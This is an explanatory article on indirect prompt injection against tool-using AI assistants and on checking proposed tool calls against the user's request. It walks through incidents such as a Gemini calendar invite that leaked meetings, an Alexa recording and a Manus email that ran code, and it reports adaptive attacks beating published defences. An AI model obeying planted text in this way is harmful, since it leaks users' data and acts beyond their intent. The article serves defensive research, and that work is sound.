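# Checking AI assistants' actions against their users' intent before they run

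## How an assistant mistakes what it reads for what it was told

An AI assistant is a large language model connected to other software, so that it can search a mailbox, edit a calendar, make a purchase or run a command as well as produce text. To do what its user asks, it has to read text the user didn't write, such as emails, web pages, shared files, calendar entries, notifications and the output of other programs. The model receives both this material and the user's request as text, so it can mistake a sentence in the material for an instruction from the user. A stranger who inserts such a sentence, for example by sending an email, can sometimes get the assistant to act on it with the user's accounts and permissions.

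Much of the work on this problem tries to detect, mark or remove suspect text before the model acts on it. Another approach waits until the assistant is about to act, for example by sending a message or deleting a file, and checks whether the user asked for that action. Following an assistant through a single task helps show what such a check would have to do.

### One turn of an assistant

Suppose a user types "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice". This is an explicit command, an instruction the user gives the assistant directly. Everything else the assistant reads while carrying it out is ambient context, whether a colleague, a website or a program produced it.

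*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the stages of such a turn and notes that details vary between products. The application first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the user's sentence, and any stored memory or documents it adds. The model then processes the prompt. It cannot open files by itself, so its first step is to emit a tool call, a structured request to run a function, which here might be a file search for "quarterly report". The orchestration layer, which is ordinary software around the model, runs the search under the user's login and appends the result to the prompt. The model processes the longer prompt and emits a second call, send_email, with Alice's address as the recipient and the report as the attachment. The orchestration layer runs this call too, which sends the email.

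Unlike the search, sending the email changed something outside the conversation. That makes it a side effect, like deleting a file or disclosing a secret. Side effects are what matter for safety, because many are hard to undo.

Suppose someone who can edit the report has inserted a line asking for a copy to be sent to an outside address. The search result brings that line into the prompt along with the revenue figures. If the model treats it as part of the job, it emits another send_email call, or the same call with two recipients. The orchestration layer has no reason to reject the call, because the format is valid, the user's login permits sending mail, and the user did want that attachment to go to somebody. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. An attacker with no access to the assistant plants instructions in ambient context, and the assistant carries them out.

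Repeated cycles of reading and planning increase the risk because, as Díaz and colleagues point out, each cycle gives planted text another chance to influence the assistant. An assistant may also summarise a malicious document and store the summary in its memory, where it can influence later, unrelated sessions.

### Labels that the model has to learn

A language model processes a prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers label the parts of the prompt with special tokens that mark where each part begins and which role it belongs to. OpenAI's documentation for its harmony response format ranks the roles by priority when instructions conflict: system first, then developer, user, assistant, and finally tool, which labels the output of a tool call. The planted line in the quarterly report has the tool label, so under this ranking the model should always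 follow the user's instructions over it when the two conflict.

But the label is only more tokens in the same sequence. Nothing outside the model stops text under the tool label from influencing the next token exactly as a user's request would. The model must learn from training examples to treat the two differently.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces role labels back to a formatting habit. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a question might produce another question. People who wanted an answer began writing "User:" and "Assistant:" into the prompt. Developers later replaced these words with special tokens that the application inserts, and added further roles as engineering needs came up. They also came to rely on the labels for security, which no one had planned.

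To find out how far the labels determine what happens inside a model, Ye and colleagues built role probes. They took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five different role labels in turn. They then trained a linear classifier to identify a token's label from the model's internal state at that token. Since the words were identical under all five labels, the classifier could learn only from the label's effect on the internal state. For a token *t* with internal state *h*ₜ, they call the probability P(user | *h*ₜ) its Userness, and they define Toolness the same way.

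They then ran the probes on four models, using text from 200 real chatbot conversations. When they put the users' messages under the tool label, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never went above 20%. If the label had controlled the representation, Userness would have dropped to about zero, so how the text was written largely determined how the model represented it.

A model could represent a passage as user-like and still not follow it, so a second experiment, which tested the model's behaviour, provides stronger evidence. Ye and colleagues wrapped the same command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in 212 different framings, some of which stated that the text came from the user. They placed the result in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and sampled 1,000 attempts. The attack success rate, meaning the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended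 effect, was 2% in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% in the group with the highest.

A test on harmful requests in chat comes closer to proving cause. The researchers planted text that imitated a model's own reasoning, then had another model rephrase it, keeping the argument but removing the characteristic style. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

The probe results cover four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is still unclear whether larger models keep the roles further apart. Another test by the same group provides some counterevidence, as all but one of the models obeyed a plain planted command in 0 to 2% of cases. The exception obeyed it in 26%. Ye and colleagues attribute the low rates to memorization, arguing that the models have learned to spot familiar attacks, such as a request to upload a file of passwords, but not to track where a request came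 from. As evidence, they cite human testers who, given time to adapt, approach 100% success against models with near-perfect scores on standard tests.

A model can resist instructions planted in the text it reads by recognising either their source or the familiar patterns of an attack. If it relies on familiar patterns, it has to treat the same request as suspect when its own user makes it. It also has little to go on when an attack has no familiar pattern, as with "Send a copy to this address", which people ask their assistants to do every day.

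### Why a database can keep commands and data apart

Database programmers have a real solution to a problem that looks much like this one. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a fragment of query language where a name should go, the web application pastes it into a database query, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the application send the command with a gap in it and supply the visitor's text separately as a value for the gap. By then the engine has already fixed what the command does, so nothing in the value can become a command.

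A prompt has no built-in separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C describes a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to ignore its instructions and approve the application. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, even if the developer thinks of the CV as data. Developers can highlight the data, train models to give it less weight, or run a detector over it. These methods try to add a distinction that the model itself does not make, and David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can mitigate SQL injection.

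Díaz and colleagues advise developers to maintain an unambiguous distinction between trusted instructions and external content. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google's Approach to AI Agent Security*, objected that the advice implies "a solution that does not exist". Díaz and colleagues acknowledge this limitation a few lines after giving the advice, conceding that current models do not provide "rigorous separation" between the parts of a prompt. Willison's objection is still fair, because developers can only approximate the distinction, and one who takes the advice at face value may think that delimiters have solved the problem.

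### The confused deputy

The underlying weakness is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The staff gave a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, permission to write to the system directory where it was stored, so that it could record statistics in a file there. Users of the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output. One of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

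Every part worked as its programmers intended. The compiler wrote where its user told it to, and the operating system checked a permission that the compiler held. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and the permission on its home directory, and could not specify which one it was using for a particular write. A confused deputy is a program like this one, which holds legitimate authority that someone leads it to use on their behalf.

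The assistant with the doctored report fits the description closely. It has the user's authority to send mail, but a stranger supplied the outside address. The mail server checks only whether the user's account has permission to send mail, so it accepts the message.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes, and his reasons for rejecting them apply to assistants with little change. Forbidding the compiler to write debugging output to the system directory would block people with a legitimate reason to put output there. Forbidding it to write only to the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until Hardy needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s to write them down.

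He recommended using capabilities instead. A capability is an object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would get one capability for its statistics file, and its user would have to hand over another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to hand over.

Applied to the assistant, this would mean that an address in an email must carry its provenance, the record of where it came from, and that an address whose provenance was "a line in a retrieved file" would not be enough to send anything. This is harder with a language model than with Hardy's compiler, which kept its own file name and the user's in separate places. The address in a model's tool call could have come from anywhere in the prompt and shows no trace of its origin. For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable"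 deputies. He concludes that designers should spend less effort on keeping malicious text away from the model and more on safeguards outside it that constrain what the system can do.

### Where a check can stand

Input sanitisation means detecting, marking or removing suspect instructions before the model acts on the text, and some attacks get past it. Runtime validation comes later. After the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs, some component compares the call with what the user wanted.

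In the example, the comparison seems easy. The user has permitted the assistant to find one report and send it to one person. Those operations, targets and effects make up the authorised scope, and sending a copy to an outside address is beyond it. The comparison gets harder when the user knows two people called Alice, or when the file the search returns is a draft with a note pointing to the final version. Following the note would be helpful, but a stranger could have written it.

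No attacker needs to be involved. Díaz and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to "email Mike about the project update", and the assistant picks the wrong Mike and discloses something confidential. Input sanitisation cannot catch this error because the prompt contains no malicious text. A check on the action could at least detect that the user did not specify which Mike to email.

Fixed rules, a reviewer model or the user can make the comparison. A reviewer model is a separate model that allows or blocks the assistant's proposed actions, while the user approves or refuses a particular action in a confirmation. Each of these checks interferes with ordinary work when there is no attack. A rule against all outside email would have protected the quarterly report, but it would also stop every invoice to a customer. Researchers therefore report benign utility alongside the attack success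 rate. Benign utility is the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant completes when no attack is present.

### A calendar invitation

In January 2026 the security firm Miggo disclosed a flaw in Gemini, Google's assistant, that follows the pattern of the doctored report almost exactly. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sends the target a calendar invitation with instructions in ordinary language in its description. Nothing happens until the target asks Gemini something harmless, such as whether there are any meetings on Tuesday. To answer, Gemini reads the calendar, including the description. It then follows the instructions by summarising the target's meetings for a given day, writing the summary into the description of a new calendar event, and giving the target an innocuous reply. In many company calendars, the attacker could see the new event and read the summary of the private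 meetings. Google confirmed the vulnerability and fixed it. Both published accounts describe a researchers' demonstration, and neither mentions actual victims.

Gemini lacked a boundary between an invitation's description, which anyone able to send an invitation can write, and the question that the user typed. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* quotes Miggo's comment that the planted text was "plausible as a user request" and did harm only when the model carried it out with its tools' permissions. A user might well ask for a summary of the day's meetings in a new calendar entry, so a filter that looks for suspicious wording would have had little to catch.

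The user had asked a question that the assistant could answer just by reading, but the assistant was about to create a calendar event. No check compared the proposed call with the request, and even a crude one would have caught the mismatch. Google already had a mechanism that could have acted on it. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a system that makes Gemini ask for confirmation before certain risky operations, such as deleting a calendar event. Creating an event on a shared calendar can also be risky, though it looks milder than deleting one, because the description goes to everyone who can see the event. Creating an event can therefore amount to sending a message.

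Google's help page *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* mentions an "Undo" option in the notification about a completed action. This helps with a mistaken entry but does little against this attack, because the attacker has already read the information by the time the event is removed.

### A conversation at home

The second case is from 2018, before assistants ran on large language models. A couple in Portland had Amazon Echo speakers, which respond to the name Alexa, throughout their home. An employee of the husband got in touch after receiving audio recordings of what was going on in their house (Fortune, 2018). According to WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple's conversation*, he sent the couple the file, and they realised that their speaker had in effect bugged them.

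Amazon's reconstruction of the event, which Gruber (2018) reproduces, is a chain of four mishearings. The speaker turned on because a word in the background sounded like "Alexa". It then took part of the conversation for a request to send a message and asked aloud, "To whom?" It matched some of the talk that followed to a name in the couple's contacts. Finally, it asked whether that name was right, took something else in the conversation for "right", and sent the message. Amazon called the event very rare. Gruber also found the chain unlikely, but could think of no likelier explanation.

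The couple were talking to each other, and nobody had planted anything. The smart speaker had no dependable way to separate speech addressed to it from speech it overheard. The same boundary was missing in the calendar case, but here the ambient context was the user's own words.

Alexa's checkpoint asked for the recipient and then for confirmation, but Alexa listened for the answer through the same microphone, in the same room, with the same speech recognition that had just misheard the request. Gruber said that a device that can take background conversation for a confirmation has "a big problem". A tap on a phone would have been more reliable, since two people chatting do not produce one by accident.

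Comparing the action with the request would not have helped here either, because the error was in the speaker's record of the request. By the time the speaker was ready to send, that record contained only "send message" and a contact's name, and the message it sent matched the record.

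## What filtering the input catches and what it misses

Developers protect an assistant from attacks in its input in four main ways. They can run a classifier over the text it reads, mark that text as untrusted, cut it down to the data the task needs, or train the model to rank instructions by their source. All four stop many known attacks, but they are much less effective against an attacker who studies the defence. A filter that never sees the user's request also has a limit that better training cannot remove.

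### Classifiers that flag instructions

A classifier that filters input is usually a small language model, separate from the assistant. It scores how likely a piece of text, such as an email the assistant has just fetched, is to contain an injected instruction. When the score passes a threshold, the application withholds the text or returns a stock refusal. Developers train the classifier on harmless prompts and known attacks, and they can add it to any assistant without changing the assistant's model.

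A classifier that filters the input can miss attacks that don't resemble its training examples, and it sometimes flags harmless text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, measured the effect of these false alarms on AgentDojo, a test suite in which an assistant works through simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. An assistant running on Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of the ordinary tasks with no defence and 39% with a detector from the firm Protect AI. In some of the attack tests, this detector misclassified the confidential data as an attack and redacted it, which protected the data by accident. PromptGuard, another detector, had almost no effect on the number of tasks completed, but the suite's standard attack still succeeded in 26% of cases, compared with 30% with no detector.

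### Marking untrusted text

In spotlighting, the application wraps each tool result in unusual delimiters, and the model has standing instructions to ignore any commands between them. A related method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the model reads it again just before acting. Both methods make the prompt slightly longer but leave the text of the tool result unchanged.

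Because both methods remove nothing from the input, they usually have little effect on ordinary tasks. With either method, Gemini 2.5 Pro's task completion rate stayed within about one percentage point of its rate with no defense. But the rate for Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, dropped from 57% to 39% under spotlighting.

Like role labels, the marks work only if the model acts on them. Repeating the user's request has a different weakness. Nasr and colleagues found that attackers commonly got past it by presenting their task as something the assistant had to do before it could finish the user's. Such text doesn't conflict with the user's request, so repeating the request doesn't make the model less likely to follow the attacker's text.

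### Keeping only the data the task needs

A tool result often contains far more than the assistant needs. To send an email, the assistant needs an address, but a contact lookup may also return a phone number, a description and comments, any of which can contain planted text. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a filter that removes this excess. Before each tool call, the system has the model specify the data the call should return, its format, and any limits on its values, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the model extracts the values that fit and drops everything else, including any instructions.

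This fails when the user wants a summary of a whole email, because then the entire body is the data. For such cases, Yu and colleagues add a second step, in which they show the text to the model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it doesn't, the text passes. If it does, the system either rejects the text or has the model delete the passages that triggered the call.

On AgentDojo, the two steps together cut the success rate of the strongest attack on three open models from between 22% and 30% to about 0.5% or less. The attack still succeeded 4% to 6% of the time against a detector and 13% to 25% of the time against spotlighting. But the two steps also sharply reduced benign utility, from 62% to 48% on one model, from 49% to 29% on another, and from 84% to 45% on the third. Part of the loss came from the second step, in which models with stronger reasoning more often misclassified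 ordinary data as a trigger and deleted information that the task needed.

Yu and colleagues used three fixed attack wordings, so it is unclear how well the method would work against an attacker who tailored the wording to get past the parser. They also describe an attack that the method misses by design. A user asks the assistant to send a payment to Doctor John, and the assistant looks up his email address. A planted line gives the attacker's address as Doctor John's. The address has the right format and answers the question the assistant asked, so the parser passes it on.

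### Training a model to rank its sources

Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train models to follow the ranking of roles, which they called the "instruction hierarchy". StruQ, from the same year, added a special separator between instructions and data and fine-tuned a model on examples of injected instructions to teach it to ignore commands in the data. Meta SecAlign followed in 2025 with similar training for assistants that use tools. These methods train the model itself on examples, so it needs no separate filter when it runs, but developers have to repeat the training whenever they update the underlying model.

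Nasr and colleagues tested both Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, a fine-tuned version of it. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded in 35% of cases on the original model and 5% on the fine-tuned one. When the researchers let the attack adapt to its target, it succeeded in 100% of cases on the original model and 96% on the fine-tuned one, though the median number of tries needed for a first success rose from 14 to 37.

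Many of the texts that succeeded against the trained models imitated system-level instructions, which rank above the part of the prompt where the texts appeared. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a model's internal representation of a passage depends more on its style than on its label.

### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set is a list of attack texts that worked on some earlier model. Developers can tune a defence to stop nearly all of these attacks without making it much harder to beat, because a real attacker can write new ones. An adaptive attacker writes for the particular defence and changes the text after each failure.

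Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences in this way. Among them, spotlighting, prompt sandwiching and RPO change the prompt, while Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign change the model through training. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are classifiers. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a third party tries to get forbidden output from the model.

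The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, each rely on a test that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel tells a second model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, Data Sentinel treats this as a sign that it followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the assistant twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, MELON attributes it to the tool results, because the second run did not include the user's request.

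In every attack, the attacker repeatedly proposes texts, scores the defended system's responses, keeps the most promising texts and revises them. In the version the researchers used most, one language model wrote the variants and another scored them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 tries per test case. The researchers also trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, tried a gradient-based method on one defence, and ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

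These are the results for the defences that the group tested on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Benign utility | Success of the standard attack | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
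| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard and MELON stopped the standard attack completely, so testing only that attack would have revealed no weakness in either. PIGuard also best resisted attacks adapted to the defence, but the assistant it protected failed at more than half of its ordinary work. Adapted attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ and in 96% to 100% of cases against RPO and Circuit Breakers. Against Data Sentinel, attackers could redirect the model from its assigned task to another one with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

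The underlying model made a larger difference than most of the defences. On GPT-5 Mini, the standard attack never succeeded, but the adaptive one succeeded in 75% of cases with no defence and 47% with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures. Results from human contestants offer some support for this. The contestants and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Among individuals who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75%.

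Unlike a stranger sending an email, these attackers could watch the assistant's tool calls, and the automated search received the detector's confidence score after each try. The researchers justify giving attackers this help as normal practice in computer security, where a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. A stranger might also get similar feedback by subscribing to the same assistant and practising on it.

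### How newer models do unaided

The models in those tests date from 2025 or earlier. Even without a filter, models now resist injection better than the early ones did, though published rates vary enormously with the type of attack and how researchers count.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt usually succeeded only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user showed no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

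The lower success rates that Dziemian and colleagues report aren't directly comparable with the 90% and more in the earlier tests. Dziemian and colleagues count the share of attempts that succeed, while Nasr and colleagues count the share of test cases in which at least one of up to 800 attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 attempts give a 63% chance of success. At 8.5%, 30 attempts give 93%. These are rough estimates, because real attempts are not independent and some scenarios are much harder than others, but they show how a low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of success.

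The contestants could see the whole conversation preceding the planted text and knew which tool call they had to produce, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The competition has continued with newer models and scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds up to August 2026.

*INFUSE* (2026), a test suite for assistants that use tools, reports a higher average. A language model judged that attacks compromised 19.6% of runs on undefended models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was only 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, so the figure is not evidence of robustness. No model openly refused the planted instructions in more than 1% of runs.

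Some newer models resist blunt commands very well. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests attacks on compliance documents that models generate. The attacks had a mean success rate of 10.7% against Claude Sonnet 5, compared with 55.8% against the older GPT-4o and 84% to 90% against three small open models. Attacks that tried to override Sonnet 5's instructions never succeeded, and three other kinds succeeded in 1% to 5% of trials. These rates are all well below the mean, so another kind of attack must have succeeded much more often. It was probably falsification, which uses false statements in a source document that need not look like instructions, and which succeeded in every trial against GPT-4o.

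Adapted attacks still worked better than crude ones in 2026. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes researchers who trained a model to write emails that plant a false note in an assistant's memory while keeping its visible reply innocuous. In tests with the assistant working in the background, these emails succeeded in 87.5% of runs with GPT-5.4 and 71.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Crude versions mostly failed. Each test began with the email already in the inbox, so a spam filter had no chance to stop it.

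### Why a filter needs the user's request

Many of the texts that got past the classifiers looked harmless. Nasr and colleagues think that a detector could not have flagged them out of context without also flagging much more ordinary text. Better training would help only up to a point, for a reason that can be set out in four steps:

1. Whether acting on an instruction harms the user depends on what the user asked for.
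2. The same sentence can therefore be a wanted step in one task and an attack in another.
3. A filter that takes in only the text has to treat the sentence the same way in both tasks.
4. So the filter is wrong in at least one of them.

Suppose the quarterly report begins with the line "Please send a copy to the auditors at this address". Following that line is part of the task if the user said "send this to everyone named at the top", but it could disclose the report to a stranger if the user said "send this to Alice".

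The second step holds for some sentences but not others. Suppose following a sentence would be harmful in a fraction *q* of the tasks where it appears. A filter that always blocks the sentence is wrong in 1 − *q* of those tasks, and one that always allows it is wrong in *q* of them. Either way, the filter's error rate on that sentence is at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. For a command to ignore all previous instructions and upload a password file, *q* is close to 1, so a good classifier can be right nearly every time. Classifiers might be enough if attackers had to write commands like that.

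Attackers can word their instructions like ordinary correspondence. If one in a thousand requests to send a copy somewhere is an attack, and the filter can't distinguish it by its wording, the filter makes the fewest errors by allowing all thousand, including the attack. Dziemian and colleagues designed their scenarios so that the harmful action always resembled what the assistant was already doing, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read while sorting the inbox.

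This argument doesn't apply to spotlighting and instruction training, because they leave the decision to the assistant's own model, which sees the user's request. But the model can misjudge who gave an instruction. Even a model that always got this right could not simply ignore every instruction in ambient context, because people sometimes ask assistants to work through the to-do list in a file.

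The third step of the argument would be false if the filter also saw the user's request. Yu and colleagues tried something close to this by giving their parser the whole conversation. With Qwen3 32B, attack success fell slightly, from 0.77% to 0.69%, and benign utility rose from 64% to 72%. With gpt-oss-120b, attack success fell from 1.74% to 1.24%, but utility fell by two points. Llama 3.1 70B gained no protection and lost 12 points of utility. Extra context can therefore help somewhat, at least with models that can make use of it, so the argument cannot show that every filter must fail.

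Giving the filter the user's request still doesn't settle the case of Doctor John. The user wants to pay him, and the planted line supplies what the payment requires. To detect the problem, the filter would need information about who could have written that line, which is in neither the request nor the line.

An input filter can't compare an email with a request the user hasn't made yet. The MemGhost emails arrive during a routine inbox check, and the false note they plant does its damage in a later session, when the user asks about something else. One of these notes concerned the user's daily limit for bank transfers, which the user had not yet asked about when the email arrived.

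A filter also has to predict what the assistant will do with the text. Yu and colleagues' second step and MELON avoid some of that prediction by running the model and examining the tool calls it produces. This is close to runtime validation, which can catch a bad call even when the text that led to it looked harmless.

### A warning that came too late

The timing of a check matters as much as its accuracy. In October 2026, TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* described tests by the security firm Salt Labs on Manus, an assistant that users can connect to Gmail. The researchers sent an email with hidden instructions, and Manus reported in its reply that the email was malicious. According to Salt Labs, however, the assistant seemed to have started following the instructions, and a security mechanism interrupted it only when the action looked dangerous.

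The researchers then disguised the instructions with an unusual encoding. Manus decoded the content, apparently to display it, and in the process ran the email's code on the server where the assistant runs. It warned the owner only afterwards. The code was a simple test, and Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar, the technique no longer works.

This attack would count as detected, but the owner learned about the code only after it had run, when a warning could help only with the clean-up. Salt Labs concluded that guardrails on prompts and model behaviour are "necessary but not sufficient", and that security has to cover what an assistant does with its tools. Reading an email does not require running a program that its sender supplied, so a check before the code ran could have stopped it without recognising the disguise.

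## Working out what the user has authorised

A check that runs before an action with side effects needs a record of what the user wanted. The record has to come from sources that outsiders cannot write to, because otherwise an attacker could plant both an instruction and the permission for it. Few sources qualify, mainly the user's own messages and the developer's tool definitions, which list each function and the values it takes.

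*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) separates three things that people tend to call intent. Expressed intent is what the user typed. Inferred intent is a program's interpretation of that text, and authorised intent is the part of the interpretation that the application's policies allow. An attacker who can't alter the user's message can't change the expressed intent, but a model can still misread the message, and the misreading goes into the record.

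*IntentGuard*, by Cong, Qiao and colleagues, stores the user's message word for word and passes it unchanged to every later check. This rules out a faulty paraphrase, but each check then has to interpret again what a request such as "send it to Alice" permits. Other systems do more of that work in advance.

### A list of goals

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Task Shield*, have a language model extract every instruction from the user's message and store them as a list of goals. "Find the quarterly report and send it to Alice" would give two. When the assistant later proposes a tool call, or a tool result turns out to contain instructions, a model scores how much each new instruction *e* contributes to each user goal *t*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Task Shield adds up the scores:

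S(*e*) = Σₜ s(*e*, *t*)

It objects only if the total is zero. In that case it stops the tool call and reminds the assistant of the user's goals.

Jia and colleagues chose this seemingly lax threshold because the model sometimes rejected legitimate preparation when they asked it for a plain yes or no. Checking which meeting rooms are free, for instance, doesn't book one, but the booking depends on it. With graded scores, a step like this needs only a low score to pass. But so does an attack disguised as preparation, a trick that often defeated prompt sandwiching.

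The list of goals comes only from the user, so planted text can't change it. However, the scoring model also reads the conversation history, including tool results, and text planted there can influence how it compares actions with the goals.

Jia and colleagues also tested the parts of the system separately, on AgentDojo's simulated chat workspace with GPT-4o-mini. Checking only the tool calls, which is runtime validation in the strict sense, cut the attack success rate from 57% to 8%. Checking only the incoming tool results cut it to 5%, and doing both cut it to 1%. The full system needs extra model calls for every reply and every tool result, and the median conversation took 63 seconds instead of 6.

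### A plan written in isolation

Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, record expected actions instead of goals. A separate planner receives the user's instruction *I* and the tool definitions *T*, but nothing the assistant retrieves. It produces a reference set of tool calls:

S_ref = P(*I*, *T*)

PlanGuard then checks each call the assistant proposes in up to two stages. In the first, ordinary code compares the call with the set. If the tool and all its values match an entry exactly, the call runs. If the tool isn't in the set, PlanGuard blocks the call. If the tool is in the set but the values differ, the call goes to the second stage, where a model judges whether the difference is harmless.

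The first stage alone stopped every attack, but it also raised false alarms in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Gong and Deng attribute this to variations in format, such as "last_week" in the plan and "lastweek" in the call. Adding the second stage cut the rates to 1% and 3%. The request about Alice would also need the second stage. The planner never reads the contacts, so its plan can't include her address, and the assistant's call couldn't match it exactly.

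Gong and Deng reported an attack success rate of zero for the full system and called this result structural, since planted text never reaches the planner. That explanation holds for tools missing from the plan, but not for the values the second stage accepts, because the model there also reads the assistant's reasoning, which the assistant may have produced after reading planted text. InjecAgent, the benchmark they used, has 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, so checking the tool's name can stop many of the attacks. The line planted in the quarterly report calls for send_email, the same tool the user needs, so only the second stage could stop it.

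A set of authorised actions also doesn't limit how many times each one may occur. If it contains the email to Alice, an identical second email would match too. *Agenra* (2026) describes a record that includes this limit, so permission for one email doesn't cover a second.

### A graph of steps and sources

Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *SIEVE*, add the provenance that each value should have. Before the assistant starts, a model turns the user's request and the tool definitions into an intent graph. Each node is an expected tool call, and each edge shows which call must come first. The graph ties every value in a call to one of three kinds of source:

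- Literal: a fixed value from the user's message, such as an amount of $50.
- Field: a named field in the result of an earlier step.
- Output: something in the result of an earlier step, when the graph can't specify in advance which part.

Suppose the file search and the contact search each return a list. Under the rules in Liang and colleagues' prompt, "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice" would produce a record along these lines:

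| Step | Tool | Value needed | Permitted source | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_files | query | "quarterly report", in the user's message | Literal |
| 2 | search_contacts | name | "Alice", in the user's message | Literal |
| 3 | send_email | recipient | the result of step 2 | Output |
| 3 | send_email | attachment | the result of step 1 | Output |

Step 3 can run only after steps 1 and 2 succeed, and each step can run only once. Code can approve both searches by comparing the values. It can't approve the email, because the prompt forbids the model that writes the graph from picking an item by its position in a list, and nobody knows yet which result will be the right Alice. If the contact tool returned a single record with an address field, the source would be a Field and code could compare the addresses.

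Now suppose the assistant follows the planted line. If it sends Alice her email and then proposes another to the outside address, no step is left for the second email to match, and SIEVE classifies it as a deviation. If it proposes one email with both recipients, the call matches step 3 but code can't resolve the recipient. Either way, the call goes to a reviewer model, which scores how necessary it is for the user's task. SIEVE combines that score with three weaker signals:

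S = 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × relevance + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

SIEVE runs a tool call that scores 0.8 or more, blocks one that scores 0.5 or less, and asks the user to confirm anything in between. The risk value depends only on the tool. It is 0.5 for sending an email and 1.0 for transferring money, which changes the total score by only 0.05. Even with full marks on relevance and source reliability, an email needs a necessity score of about 0.79 to run without confirmation, and a transfer needs about 0.86. The decision therefore rests mostly on one model's judgement, but SIEVE uses that judgement less often than a version that reviewed every monitored action. It made 2.05 review calls per task instead of 3.60 and completed just as many ordinary tasks.

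### Patterns from past runs

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, supplement the user's request with evidence of how the assistant normally works. They collect records of legitimate runs and of runs in which an attack succeeded. For each run, they identify which lookups came before each action and whether the action's values came from the user's message or from something the assistant had retrieved.

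Agent-Sentry allows a proposed action if its pattern has appeared only in legitimate runs, and blocks it if the pattern has appeared only in attacks. When the pattern has appeared in both or is new, a model judges whether the action fits the user's request. The model receives the request, the earlier tool calls and the proposed action, but no retrieved text.

The shortcut for familiar patterns saves time, but it doesn't compare the action with the user's request. An email to the wrong Mike follows the same pattern as one to the right Mike, so if that pattern had appeared only in legitimate runs, the email would go out with no check on the recipient.

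On a set of 6,733 runs, the intent check alone let through 19% of attacks. Adding the patterns reduced this to 9.5% and raised the share of legitimate runs allowed from 91% to 95%. These figures overstate the system's performance because it had learned its patterns from the same runs. When it learned from only half of them, it allowed 80% of legitimate runs and 7.5% of attacks.

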